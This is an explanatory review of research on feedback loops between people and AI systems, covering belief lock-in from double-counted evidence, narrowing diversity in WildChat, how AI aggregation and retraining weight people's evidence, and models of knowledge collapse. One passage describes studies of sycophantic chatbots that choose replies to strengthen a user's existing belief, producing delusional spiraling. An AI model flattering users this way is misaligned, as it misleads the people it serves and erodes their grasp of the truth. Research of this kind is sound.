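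The argument has three premises. Experiments support the first two, which are that people learn from the model and that the model learns from people through pretraining and preference training. The third is that neither side allows for its own earlier influence on the other. Developers treat people's ratings as an independent record of what people want, and users treat the chatbot as a neutral third party. A belief that someone passed to the model therefore comes back looking like independent support, and both sides count the same evidence again in every round. If they trust each other enough, confidence grows faster than the evidence behind it, and the whole population becomes certain of something false.

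### How old evidence comes back as new

In the formal model, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number, such as the average rainfall in a valley. At each step, everyone (including the AI) makes one noisy observation. People also learn the AI's belief from the previous step, but not each other's, and the AI learns all of the people's beliefs from that step. The AI is therefore an aggregator, a system that combines many people's beliefs into one answer and gives that answer back to them.

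Everyone reports an estimate and a level of confidence. It is convenient to count confidence in observations, so that a confidence of 5 is what five independent observations would justify. The rules for updating it are:

person's confidence = own observations so far + λ<sub>2</sub> × AI's stated confidence

AI's confidence = own observations so far + λ<sub>1</sub> × sum of people's stated confidence

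Here λ<sub>2</sub> is people's trust in the AI and λ<sub>1</sub> is the AI's trust in each person. A trust of 1 means accepting the other side's confidence in full, while a trust of 0.1 means counting ten of its claimed observations as one. Suppose a woman's five observations average 10, and the AI reports 12 with a confidence of 50. If her trust in the AI is 0.1, she counts its report as five observations, so her estimate moves to 11 with a confidence of 10.

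Some of the evidence behind the AI's estimate came from her own earlier reports, so this rule is wrong to treat all of it as new. Suppose 100 people (*N* = 101) each make one observation, the AI makes none, and both trusts are 0.1. The AI adds up 100 × 0.1 × 1 and gets a confidence of 10. Each person adds a tenth of that to the 1 from their own observation, which gives them a confidence of 2. The AI's confidence then rises to 20 and each person's to 3. For a while this is justified, because the group does have 100 observations. But each person's confidence passes 100 after a hundred trips round the loop and keeps rising, although nobody has observed anything since the start.

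Each trip multiplies the confidence that people send out by (*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>, which here is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. This is a loop gain for confidence rather than error. If the trusts λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are both 0.11, the gain is 1.21 and each person's confidence passes 100 after 16 trips. If both are 0.09, the gain is 0.81 and confidence levels off at about 5.

The next table shows the results of the same rules when everyone makes a new observation at every step. After 100 steps (50 full trips), the group has made 10,100 observations. The last two columns are also measured in observations.

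| Trust in each direction | Loop gain | Confidence the AI states | Confidence its estimate deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 4,800 | 5,300 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 27,600 | 4,500 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 8.3 million | 1,300 |

Double counting does little harm in the first row, where it roughly makes up for the low trust. Another 100 steps would about double the values in the last column for the first two rows but add almost nothing in the third. When the gain is above 1, the weight of evidence in the final belief is divided by the gain for each trip later it arrives. At a gain of 1.21, everything anyone observes after step 100 gets less than 0.01% of that weight.

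### What the theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues prove that people's beliefs settle on the true value with probability 0 when the gain is above 1, and with probability 1 otherwise. Their preprint states the theorem for each person's private estimate, but that estimate is just the average of the person's own observations, so it reaches the truth whatever the AI does. The result applies to the combined belief, which includes what the person heard from the AI and is the belief analyzed in the appendix proof.

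They also ran the model 15 times at each of three gains. At 0.9 the beliefs approached the truth, and at 1.0 they also approached it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1 every run settled on a false value. According to the paper, with *N* = 101, lock-in requires only that both trusts exceed 0.1. At the threshold, where both trusts are exactly 0.1, the group becomes overconfident but still gets the right answer.

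The theorem counts a belief as false if it differs at all from the true value, and it doesn't give the size of the error. In the third row of the table, the group's estimate is as accurate as one based on 1,300 independent observations, so its typical error is about 3% of a single observation's. A group that stopped learning there would be far too confident, but its estimate would be close enough for most purposes.

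Lock-in is more dangerous when people share an error. In the model, each person's observations go wrong independently, so most errors cancel out across 100 people. If everyone's early evidence came from the same mistaken news report, averaging would not remove the mistake, and later corrections would get almost no weight. New evidence would also get almost no weight if the belief was true at first and the world then changed.

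An extension of the theorem lets trust vary between people and change slowly over time. The gain is then the AI's trust in each person multiplied by that person's trust in the AI, summed over everyone. Lock-in still follows if this sum stays above 1 by some fixed margin, so it can happen even when most people are sceptical. If the AI gives everyone a trust of 0.1, 20 people who fully trust the AI are enough for a gain of 2. The sceptics eventually adopt the same belief, because the AI's stated confidence grows without limit and even 1% of it eventually outweighs what they have seen for themselves.

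The human–AI example leaves out conversations between people, though the general theorem allows them. If each person also places a total trust of *c* in other people, the condition for lock-in becomes (*N* − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> + *c* > 1. A *c* of 0.2 would push the safe case in the table's first row over the threshold, and a *c* above 1 would produce lock-in even without AI. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) models tipping points among users who talk to one another as well as to flattering chatbots.

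### A hundred simulated people

To see whether beliefs expressed in words behave similarly, Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Each simulated person started with an opinion taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", the same model with access to the group's beliefs, and then updated their own. A larger model placed each belief on a scale from 0 to 1.

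The agents converged near an extreme on all four topics, at around 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions about Ginsburg were split at first, averaging near 0.5, but after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. The agents also converged on an extreme in repeat runs and from different starting distributions.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the agents that the authority had expertise, limited each belief to fewer than ten words, and said "you must take a unambiguous stance". An agent that is not allowed to call an issue complex has fewer intermediate positions to choose from.

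The agents may also have had a bias of their own. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) proves that if each round of interaction raises language models' average belief in a claim by a fixed amount *b*, the average after *T* rounds is the starting average plus *Tb*, up to a maximum of 1. A population that starts at 0.1 and gains 0.02 a round becomes certain of the claim after 45 rounds, even if the claim is false and no agent double counts evidence. Starting the agents from opposite majorities would help tell the two explanations apart. The model's own bias is the better explanation if they always end at the same extreme, and the loop is the better explanation if they end wherever the majority began.

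Simulated people can show that a process is possible in language models, but not how much real people trust a chatbot or when they would stop listening to it. The simulated people also received no new facts, and the questions they discussed have no agreed answer, so the simulation tests whether beliefs converge, not whether they are false or resist evidence. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to add new evidence. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to testing resistance and finds that a consensus among AI agents is far harder to remove than to establish.

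### Looking for the loop in WildChat

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in among real users. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their data. Their version has 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use, had a language model list the concepts in the rest, and sorted 5.4 million concepts into a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Most of the tests cover only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

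Their main measure of diversity takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch of a concept tree that contains both. The score is 1 if that branch is the whole tree for every pair, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 means that the branch typically contains about a thousand.

If a loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. Diversity across all concepts fell among both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 users, but the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they don't think this fully explains the difference.

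The loop should also make diversity fall faster whenever a model version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. To test this, the researchers fitted separate curves before and after each switch and checked whether the slope changed abruptly. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches with enough data. But for the last GPT-3.5 update, only two of the six measures showed a significant fall, and one showed a weak change in the opposite direction.

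To check that this wasn't only a change in who was using the site, they followed the most active 1% of users and estimated how each further update changed the diversity of the same person's messages. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (*p* = 0.07). The six measures also largely describe the same messages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

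### Other reasons diversity might fall

A change in the mix of users could produce the overall trends. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months and found that individuals barely changed how they used it. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, and came from new users who differed from the earlier ones. Hicke and Tomlinson studied tasks and writing style, not diversity of ideas, but the same could easily happen with topics.

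Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat is an unusual sample, with too many expert users and a lot of automated traffic. In a longer version of the dataset, requests to generate text grew from 23% to 55% of conversations, while simple factual queries fell from 32% to 17%. People who stop asking about assorted facts and start producing one kind of document will mention a narrower range of concepts, whatever they believe. Following individuals, as Qiu and colleagues did, should remove much of this problem. But WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled internet address, which may be shared by several people or change over time.

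Automated traffic is a particular concern because the diversity results became stronger when Qiu and colleagues added the suspected automated conversations back. Any automated conversations their filter missed would therefore have pushed the findings in the direction the researchers were looking for.

Even if the updates did narrow what people wrote, the feedback loop might not be the reason. The hypothesis requires each new version to have learned from people influenced by earlier versions. Qiu and colleagues assume that the updates included new human data, but an update can also change only how a model follows instructions or how long its answers are. Users may write different follow-up messages because the new version replies differently. If a version's pretraining text ended before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, that text would contain almost nothing that ChatGPT had shaped, so users'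 altered views could have reached the model only through later training, such as on ratings.

Current models are more likely to have been trained on such text. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation* cites an estimate that about a third of newly published web text is AI-generated or AI-assisted. Repeating the WildChat analysis on recent versions would better test the full loop, provided the developer disclosed each update's training data.

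Diversity also falls when people give up a mistake, so a fall in diversity isn't the same as lock-in. Qiu and colleagues describe falling diversity as an early indicator, call their evidence preliminary, and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

### Do people and models really double count?

Research that predates chatbots supports the premise that people count repeated evidence more than once, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* that one speaker can "sound like a chorus", even to listeners who know that the repeated statements share a source.

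They tested whether small language models make the same mistake. The models read reports about a yes-or-no question, each marked as either a new observation or a copy of an earlier one. Even after training on the correct probabilities, two models shifted by an average of about 1.0 to 1.1 in log-odds when the same observation came back through eight rounds of copying. That is enough to move a belief from 50% to roughly 74% or 26%. In a direct comparison, the models hardly distinguished a copy from a new observation.

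The researchers also trained separate versions of the same models by rewarding them for ignoring copies and responding correctly to new evidence. The shift was about 90% smaller in these versions. The training also reduced errors in a simulated loop where more confident answers led people to send back more copies. But the models learned to use existing labels, and text on the web rarely shows which claims came from a chatbot.

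Telling a model to count each source once can make its answers worse. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested four current models on six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. In some cases the reports from one source were exact copies, and in others they erred independently, so that three agreeing reports deserved three times the weight of one. In the independent cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly and gave worse answers as a result, with probabilities typically off by about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also got worse when the reports were independent but improved when they were copies, which suggests it had been overcounting the copies. A developer who discarded all AI-influenced text as repetition would lose real evidence in the same way.

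A single user can also end up with circular evidence. In Qiu's model, the AI only reports what people have told it, and one person and one AI lock in only if λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> is above 1, so at least one of them must trust the other more than itself. This condition is unnecessary if the AI flatters the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who forms a hypothesis from one piece of evidence and asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot supplies examples that fit the hypothesis, and she treats them as a fair sample of the world. She grows more confident, but her chance of having picked the right hypothesis does not change. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that sometimes picks the reply, true or false, that will most strengthen the user's belief in what she has just said. In the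 basic version, the user reasons perfectly except that she assumes the chatbot is impartial.

When someone's beliefs reliably drift further in the direction they already lean, that is a simple statistical sign of such errors. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't predict which way the next piece of evidence will move her, because if she could, she would already have moved. The drift suggests that she is counting old evidence again or seeing only one side. Statisticians call a quantity with no predictable drift a martingale, and two members of Qiu's team later helped develop a *Martingale Score* (2025) for judging how rationally language models reason.

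### Is the gain above 1?

The threshold looks easy to cross because the gain grows with the number of people. With a million users, trust above 0.001 in each direction would be enough to cross it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as a group gets larger, and that a poll of 5 million people may sway someone less than a private talk with five friends.

How an AI combines people's views matters as much as how many people there are. The model assumes that the AI adds up everyone's confidence, so a larger audience makes it more certain. The usual way of learning from ratings instead bases its estimate on the share of raters who prefer an answer, regardless of their number. An AI that averages people's beliefs in this way has a λ<sub>1</sub> of 1/(*N* − 1), which makes the gain equal to λ<sub>2</sub>. The gain then stays below 1 for any number of people, as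 long as they trust the AI less than they trust themselves.

People also probably don't add an AI's confidence to their own without limit, since there is a limit to how certain a chatbot can sound. With any such limit, a person's own observations would eventually outweigh the chatbot's stated confidence, and lock-in would end. But this requires people to keep making observations. Someone can check a weather forecast every day, but few people ever gather first-hand evidence on whether a trade policy works.

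Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured how people respond to AI recommendations, using 60,252 pairs of beliefs recorded before and after people saw a recommendation. People who were already nearly certain hardly changed their beliefs when the AI agreed with them and changed them more when it disagreed. This is partly because a belief near 100% has little room to rise. But strongly held beliefs can still change when the AI contradicts them. In a locked-in population, the AI wouldn't contradict them because it would have learned the same belief.

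Outside checks on the facts would also lower the loop's gain. Qiu and colleagues mention human fact-checking and the abilities that models acquire without learning from people, but leave open how these interact with the loop. A model trained on computer-verified proofs, for example, has a source of correction that doesn't depend on what its users believe.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the theorem or repeated the WildChat analysis, and Qiu and colleagues did not estimate λ<sub>1</sub> or λ<sub>2</sub> from data. They propose randomized experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users. Outside researchers could run similar ones with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some people and not others. To test for lock-in and not just influence, researchers would also have to give people good evidence against the belief and check whether those who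 had spent longer in the loop were slower to accept it.

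## Retraining speed, centralisation and people's incentive to learn

A loop between people and an AI can mislead them without making anyone overconfident, if the AI gives some people's evidence too much weight. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens. In its model, each person gets one piece of evidence at the start and nothing afterwards, so the AI can only change how much each piece counts. In Qiu's model of lock-in, by contrast, everyone keeps observing the world, and the outcome depends on whether mutual trust passes a threshold.

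### Whose evidence counts

The model adds an aggregator to an account of how opinions spread that DeGroot published in 1974. Each person starts with a private estimate of an unknown number. The estimates are right on average and equally reliable, so the best possible answer is their plain average. In each round, beliefs and the AI's output change as follows:

new belief = (1 − β) × average of the people listened to + β × AI's output

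new AI output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs

Here β is a person's reliance on the AI, and ρ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast retraining. The training weights in the second line give more influence to people who publish more, for example, or whose text a developer chooses to favour. As long as everyone is linked directly or indirectly, they all end up with the same belief. The learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of the original estimates.

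Suppose Anna's estimate is 0 and Ben's is 6, so the ideal answer is 3. When they average beliefs, Anna gives herself a weight of 0.8 and Ben 0.2, while Ben gives Anna 0.4 and himself 0.6. Ben listens to Anna twice as much as she listens to him, so her initial estimate ends up counting twice as much as his. Without AI, they settle at 2, which is 1 away from the ideal answer, so the learning gap is 1.

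The next table adds an AI with β and ρ both at 0.5. Its first output is a weighted average of the original estimates, and Anna and Ben start using it in the second round.

| Round | Anna (equal training weights) | Ben | AI | Anna (0.9 on Anna, 0.1 on Ben) | Ben | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.34 | 2.82 | 2.70 | 1.14 | 1.62 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 2.66 | 2.64 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.10 |
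| Final | 2.625 | 2.625 | 2.625 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

With equal training weights, the AI cuts the learning gap from 1 to 0.375. When it learns mostly from Anna, the gap grows to 1.875. The same aggregator can therefore help or harm, depending on whose text it learns from. If Ben's training weight is *w*, the consensus is 0.75 + 3.75*w*. The AI improves the answer when *w* is between one third and about 0.87, and gives the ideal answer at 0.6. The ideal weight is above one half because it offsets how little Anna listens to Ben.

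### How fast retraining makes the result fragile

An aggregator that retrains slowly stays close to its first output, which it formed before people had influenced one another. With equal training weights, Anna and Ben settle at about 2.88 when retraining is slow (ρ = 0.9) and at 2.52 when it is fast (ρ = 0.1), because the fast AI keeps learning from beliefs that Anna has already influenced too much. But slow retraining also preserves the effect of badly chosen weights. When Anna has 0.9 of the training weight, they settle at about 0.78 with the slow AI and about 1.28 with the fast one, which is closer to the ideal.

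In practice, nobody knows exactly who listens to whom, so developers can't choose training weights to suit a particular society. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for weights that would improve learning across a range of societies, each with a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. They find that some range of weights improves learning in all of these societies if retraining is slower than a certain threshold, but no range does if it is faster.

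If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the societies the theorem covers include some in which people are more than 40 times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The theorem also covers every level of reliance on the AI, from almost none to almost total. A set of weights that helps in most of these cases but fails in one extreme case still fails the theorem's test, so the theorem doesn't show that fast retraining usually does harm.

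It also gives no threshold in days or months, because a round in the model has no fixed length. Ratings can affect an AI model within weeks and live search can pick up a page almost immediately, but those speeds can't be compared with ρ until someone measures how quickly people influence one another.

Reweighting the training data can also backfire. When both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice as large as the minority, the majority's fair share of the training weight is two thirds. Giving the majority a weight above 0.8 always produces a worse answer than having no AI, and the error grows as the groups become more segregated. When reliance on the AI is low, favouring the minority helps only if segregation is moderate. If the groups mix freely, the minority gets too much influence, and if they hardly mix, too little of the majority's evidence reaches the minority to keep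 the AI's output balanced.

### One global system or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues then give each group first-hand information about a different topic. One community might know about its health system and another about its labour market. Each topic has a local aggregator that learns only from the group informed about that topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Compared with having no aggregator, these local aggregators improve learning on both topics, regardless of how fast they retrain. Replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic.

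The global system does worse because it uses the same training weights for every topic. Giving the first group a high weight improves the system's answers on the topic that group knows but worsens them on the other topic. Real chatbots may not have this limitation. A model that relies on medical sources for medical questions and on economic sources for questions about jobs would behave more like a set of local aggregators, even if one company ran it.

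The comparison also assumes that someone has correctly identified the informed group. A local aggregator trained on people who know nothing about its topic would not have this advantage. In the model, people without information start with a belief of zero. This counts as an estimate, so any weight on them pulls the answer away from the truth. They would do less damage if they said they didn't know.

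The most important omission is new evidence. Anna and Ben can never settle below 0 or above 6, even if the true value is 8, because nobody makes another observation. An AI in this model can't report a measurement of its own, and people can't notice that its advice has failed and stop using it. The theorems cover the full loop between beliefs and retraining, but they describe how a fixed stock of evidence is divided, so they can't show whether fresh observations would correct a bad consensus or whether people who rely on AI would still bother to make any.

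### How good advice can reduce public knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, examine the supply of evidence. They start from the premise that people often produce public knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own system. If she also posts an explanation, it may help many other developers but brings her little. If an AI fixes the bug for her, she loses her main reason to investigate and never writes the explanation.

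In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge that people share, such as how diseases work, and context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms. A person who makes an effort learns more about her own case and also adds a little to general knowledge. The AI gives her accurate advice about her case but adds nothing to general knowledge.

General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it. If *X* is its precision, meaning one divided by the variance of the public's best estimate, then

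1 / next *X* = 1 / (*X* + new contributions) + rate of change

Suppose the rate of change is 0.25 and *X* is 1. Contributions of one third each round keep *X* at 1, because 1/(4/3) + 0.25 = 1. If contributions stop, *X* falls to 0.8 in the next round and keeps falling.

When general knowledge declines, people gain less from studying their own case, so they make less effort and contribute less to general knowledge, which can make it decline further. Knowledge recovers if contributions fall more slowly than the amount needed to maintain the smaller stock.

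When *X* is already very low, cutting it to a hundredth of its value has these effects:

1. The contributions needed to maintain it fall to about 1/10,000, because they are proportional to the square of *X*.
2. The chance that the public's estimate is close enough to be useful falls to about a tenth, because it is proportional to the square root of *X*. The private reward for effort falls by the same factor.
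3. If the elasticity of effort is 3, meaning that a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 3%, contributions fall to 1/1,000. This is a smaller fall than in the amount needed, so knowledge can recover. If the elasticity is 5, contributions fall to 1/100,000 and knowledge drains away.

The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about a third. The table shows the long-run outcomes for a community that starts with some general knowledge.

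| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of the AI's advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any level | One positive level, lower with more accurate advice |
| Above 4 | Below a threshold | High or zero, depending on the starting stock |
| Above 4 | Above the threshold | Zero, whatever the starting stock |

Acemoglu and colleagues call the zero outcome "knowledge collapse". In their model, the AI's advice remains accurate but becomes worthless, because they assume that knowledge of one's own case has no value without general knowledge. This assumption is plausible for a doctor interpreting a test result, but less plausible when an AI agent carries out the whole task. A person whose AI picks her investments and makes the trades could benefit without understanding bonds.

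If people's prior knowledge of their own case meets a technical restriction, the value they get from the system at its high-knowledge level rises with the AI's accuracy up to a point and then falls. The best accuracy is therefore finite and can be zero. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice still erodes general knowledge, which approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit.

### Pooling knowledge or limiting advice

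Better sharing of what people learn always helps in this model. It makes each person's effort more informative to others, which gives them more reason to make an effort. But the benefit grows slowly. In very large communities, doubling the accuracy at which complete collapse sets in requires squaring the number of people who share knowledge.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a global aggregator can make learning worse, but the two results assume different ways of combining knowledge. In the knowledge-collapse model, every contribution is unbiased and people weigh the total correctly, so a bigger pool is always better. In the example of Anna and Ben, the AI can give good evidence the wrong weights.

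The other remedy is to add noise to the AI's advice so that people have a reason to keep learning. A regulator would first suppress the advice completely until general knowledge had recovered, then allow it up to the most beneficial level of accuracy. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that issued the paper, describes this two-phase policy as necessary in general, but the paper says the first phase is unnecessary if enough general knowledge remains. Any such policy would immediately deprive people of accurate advice, and the loss it is meant to prevent depends on an elasticity that has not been measured.

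### When scarcity makes people find out for themselves

Le reaches a different result by changing the assumption about what happens when public knowledge gets worse. In the model, people need facts and can either ask an AI, which takes almost no effort, or find out for themselves. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding out subtracts 0.3, so people who find out gain 0.7. If the AI is right more than 70% of the time, people gain more by asking it, so more of them ask. Fewer people then write about facts they have checked, so the next model has worse training data and its accuracy falls. If accuracy drops below 70%, people go back to finding out for themselves and accuracy recovers.

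The AI therefore settles at 70% accuracy, and people end up no better off than without it. Anthropologists call this result Rogers' paradox. If 5% of facts change between model releases and copying is otherwise perfect, about 12% of the training text must come from people who found out the facts for themselves to keep accuracy at 70%.

The two models differ in how people respond to a shortage of knowledge. In Le's model, people work harder because the AI is no longer good enough, and this corrects the loop's errors. In Acemoglu's model, people give up because their own effort is worth less without general knowledge to build on, and this makes the errors larger. Both responses could occur in practice. A programmer who gets a wrong answer can test the code herself, while a patient who distrusts an AI's diagnosis may not know enough medicine to start checking it.

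Some of Le's assumptions also make the outcome look bleaker than it may be. When people's learning costs vary evenly between 0 and 0.6 and 30% of the training text comes directly from the model, accuracy settles at 81%. The average gain is then 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI, and people with the highest costs benefit most. If everyone has the original cost of 0.3 but can check an answer at a cost of 0.05, the average gain rises to 0.93. People who check answers correct the AI's mistakes before writing text that trains the next version, which brings independent evidence into the loop. Le tested these results only by simulating the same equations, without real users or trained models.

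Le also describes work by Collins and others on both retraining speed and the incentive to learn. They simulated people who can learn for themselves or from an AI that follows the population's average, and studied how often the AI should update. The population avoided Rogers' paradox when people could override the AI by learning again after a failed answer.

### Narrower knowledge, and a disputed tipping point

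Peterson used the term "knowledge collapse" before Acemoglu's group did. According to Le, Peterson argued that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. In Acemoglu's model, general knowledge is an estimate of a single changing number, so it can become less precise but not narrower. A society could keep very precise knowledge of a few popular subjects while losing the rest, and the model would not show the loss.

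Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe how three quantities affect one another: people's cognitive ability, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI models. Ability improves data, and better data improves models. Reliance on AI reduces people's ability and adds synthetic data, which harms both data and models. The paper describes three regimes (joint improvement, fragile balance and decline) and claims that the system enters decline when reliance passes a critical level.

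The equations don't support that claim. For any fixed level of reliance above zero, they have exactly one resting point, and the system returns to it from any start. For ability *H* and reliance *u*, the resting point is

*H* = (*a*(1 − *u*) + *r*) / (*bu*)

where *a* and *b* set how fast ability grows and declines, and *r* is outside help such as education. With *a* = *b* and no outside help, *H* is 3 when reliance is 0.25, 1 when it is 0.5 and one third when it is 0.75. Ability declines smoothly, without a tipping point. Wu and colleagues locate their critical level where the curve for data quality bends most sharply, which is not the same as a sudden change from one stable state to another.

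Their loop is also incomplete, because the AI's capability does not appear in the equation for people's ability. Better or worse AI therefore changes people only if someone adjusts the level of reliance by hand. Wu and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and don't claim to have validated it. Its useful contribution is a set of testable predictions, including that people's writing becomes less varied as they rely more on AI.

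### Would some people keep contributing anyway?

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the knowledge-collapse model leaves out overlapping generations. Everyone in the model lives for one period, has the same skills and makes an effort only for private gain. Real communities include older experts who teach, write standards and correct mistakes because they care about those who come after them. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers. Some anthropologists believe humans evolved long lives partly because grandmothers helped raise children. The experts would still have a reason to contribute even if an AI gave people good personal advice.

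A small number of such experts would make a large difference in the equations. In the earlier example, keeping *X* at 1 required contributions of one third in each round. If everyone else stopped and the experts supplied only 0.01, or 3% of that amount, *X* would settle at about 0.2 instead of falling to zero. The loss would still be serious, because the public's estimate would be within one unit of the truth 34% of the time, compared with 68% before. The argument assumes that the experts keep contributing and that new ones replace them. If novices never learn the basics because AI does their work, there may be fewer experts in the next generation.

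Acemoglu and colleagues already show that a steady supply of AI-generated knowledge would prevent complete collapse in the same way. They have in mind fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a result. Even with this supply, more accurate personal advice still lowers general knowledge. If AI also helps people pool what they know, general knowledge still vanishes when personal advice becomes very accurate, provided pooling improves slowly enough. Their result doesn't cover AI that improves pooling faster.

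Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think the ways AI can add to public knowledge deserve more weight. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as a source of new public knowledge. An assistant might also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that the public learns more from the same effort. The baseline model sets both effects to zero. The extensions partly answer this objection, but they assume that the supply of AI-generated knowledge doesn't grow as the AI improves.

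Their strongest objection concerns the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and professional pride to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI makes it less necessary. Someone doing routine work that nobody checks may stop much sooner. Collapse could therefore threaten some fields and not others. The critical value of 4 also depends on the model's details, and rises to 8 if, for example, public contributions fall only with the square root of effort.

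Kallel and El Louadi also argue that fixed categories of knowledge can't capture new skills that AI creates, and that companies have no incentive to make their products less accurate. They recall that people have feared what writing, printing and calculators would do to the mind, but acknowledge that AI can replace reasoning itself, whereas earlier tools mostly stored or spread its results.

Their claim that the model predicts a decline in the quality of AI advice is less convincing, because its equations give the advice a fixed accuracy, however little general knowledge remains. The model covers the effect of AI output on people and their public contributions, but not the effect of those contributions on the next AI. Adding that link could slow the decline in general knowledge, since worse advice would give people more reason to learn, as in Le's model.

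Fetzer thinks the model is too optimistic because it omits financial markets (*Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*). Companies can sell predictions about individuals, while checking and sharing general knowledge earns much less. If so, private incentives would weaken public knowledge even more than the model predicts. Fetzer presents no data on the size of this effect.

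### Falling contributions to public sites

The best evidence that AI reduces public contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and others, which found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, relative to similar platforms and to places with restricted access to ChatGPT. This comparison makes a general loss of interest in programming forums a less likely explanation. Activity has continued to fall since.

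Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and others, who similarly found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in subject areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute for it. Less reading can itself reduce writing, since someone who never opens an article won't notice that it needs correcting.

This evidence concerns the link from person to text, and shows that people post less, but not that they know less or that later models get worse. A drop in questions does little harm if most of the missing ones had been answered many times, but it does much more if programmers stop posting about new problems, because future models would then have no public solutions to learn from. Studies of customer-support agents and professional writers show that AI can save people time, and some people may use that time to produce other kinds of public knowledge.

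People may also be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents. Kallel and El Louadi point out that counting posts on one site doesn't show whether knowledge has been lost or has moved elsewhere. If it has moved into conversations with a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot may be able to train on it, while other developers and the public can't. Fewer organisations would then control what gets pooled and how much weight each person's evidence gets.

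They propose measuring the loss by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times and tracking what their members share across several public sites. Researchers would need to distinguish people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, since Kallel and El Louadi expect departures to matter more for a collapse. This design would still mainly capture the short-term response. Professional norms and training requirements could change over many years, and the model's long-run outcome depends on how much effort people make after those changes.
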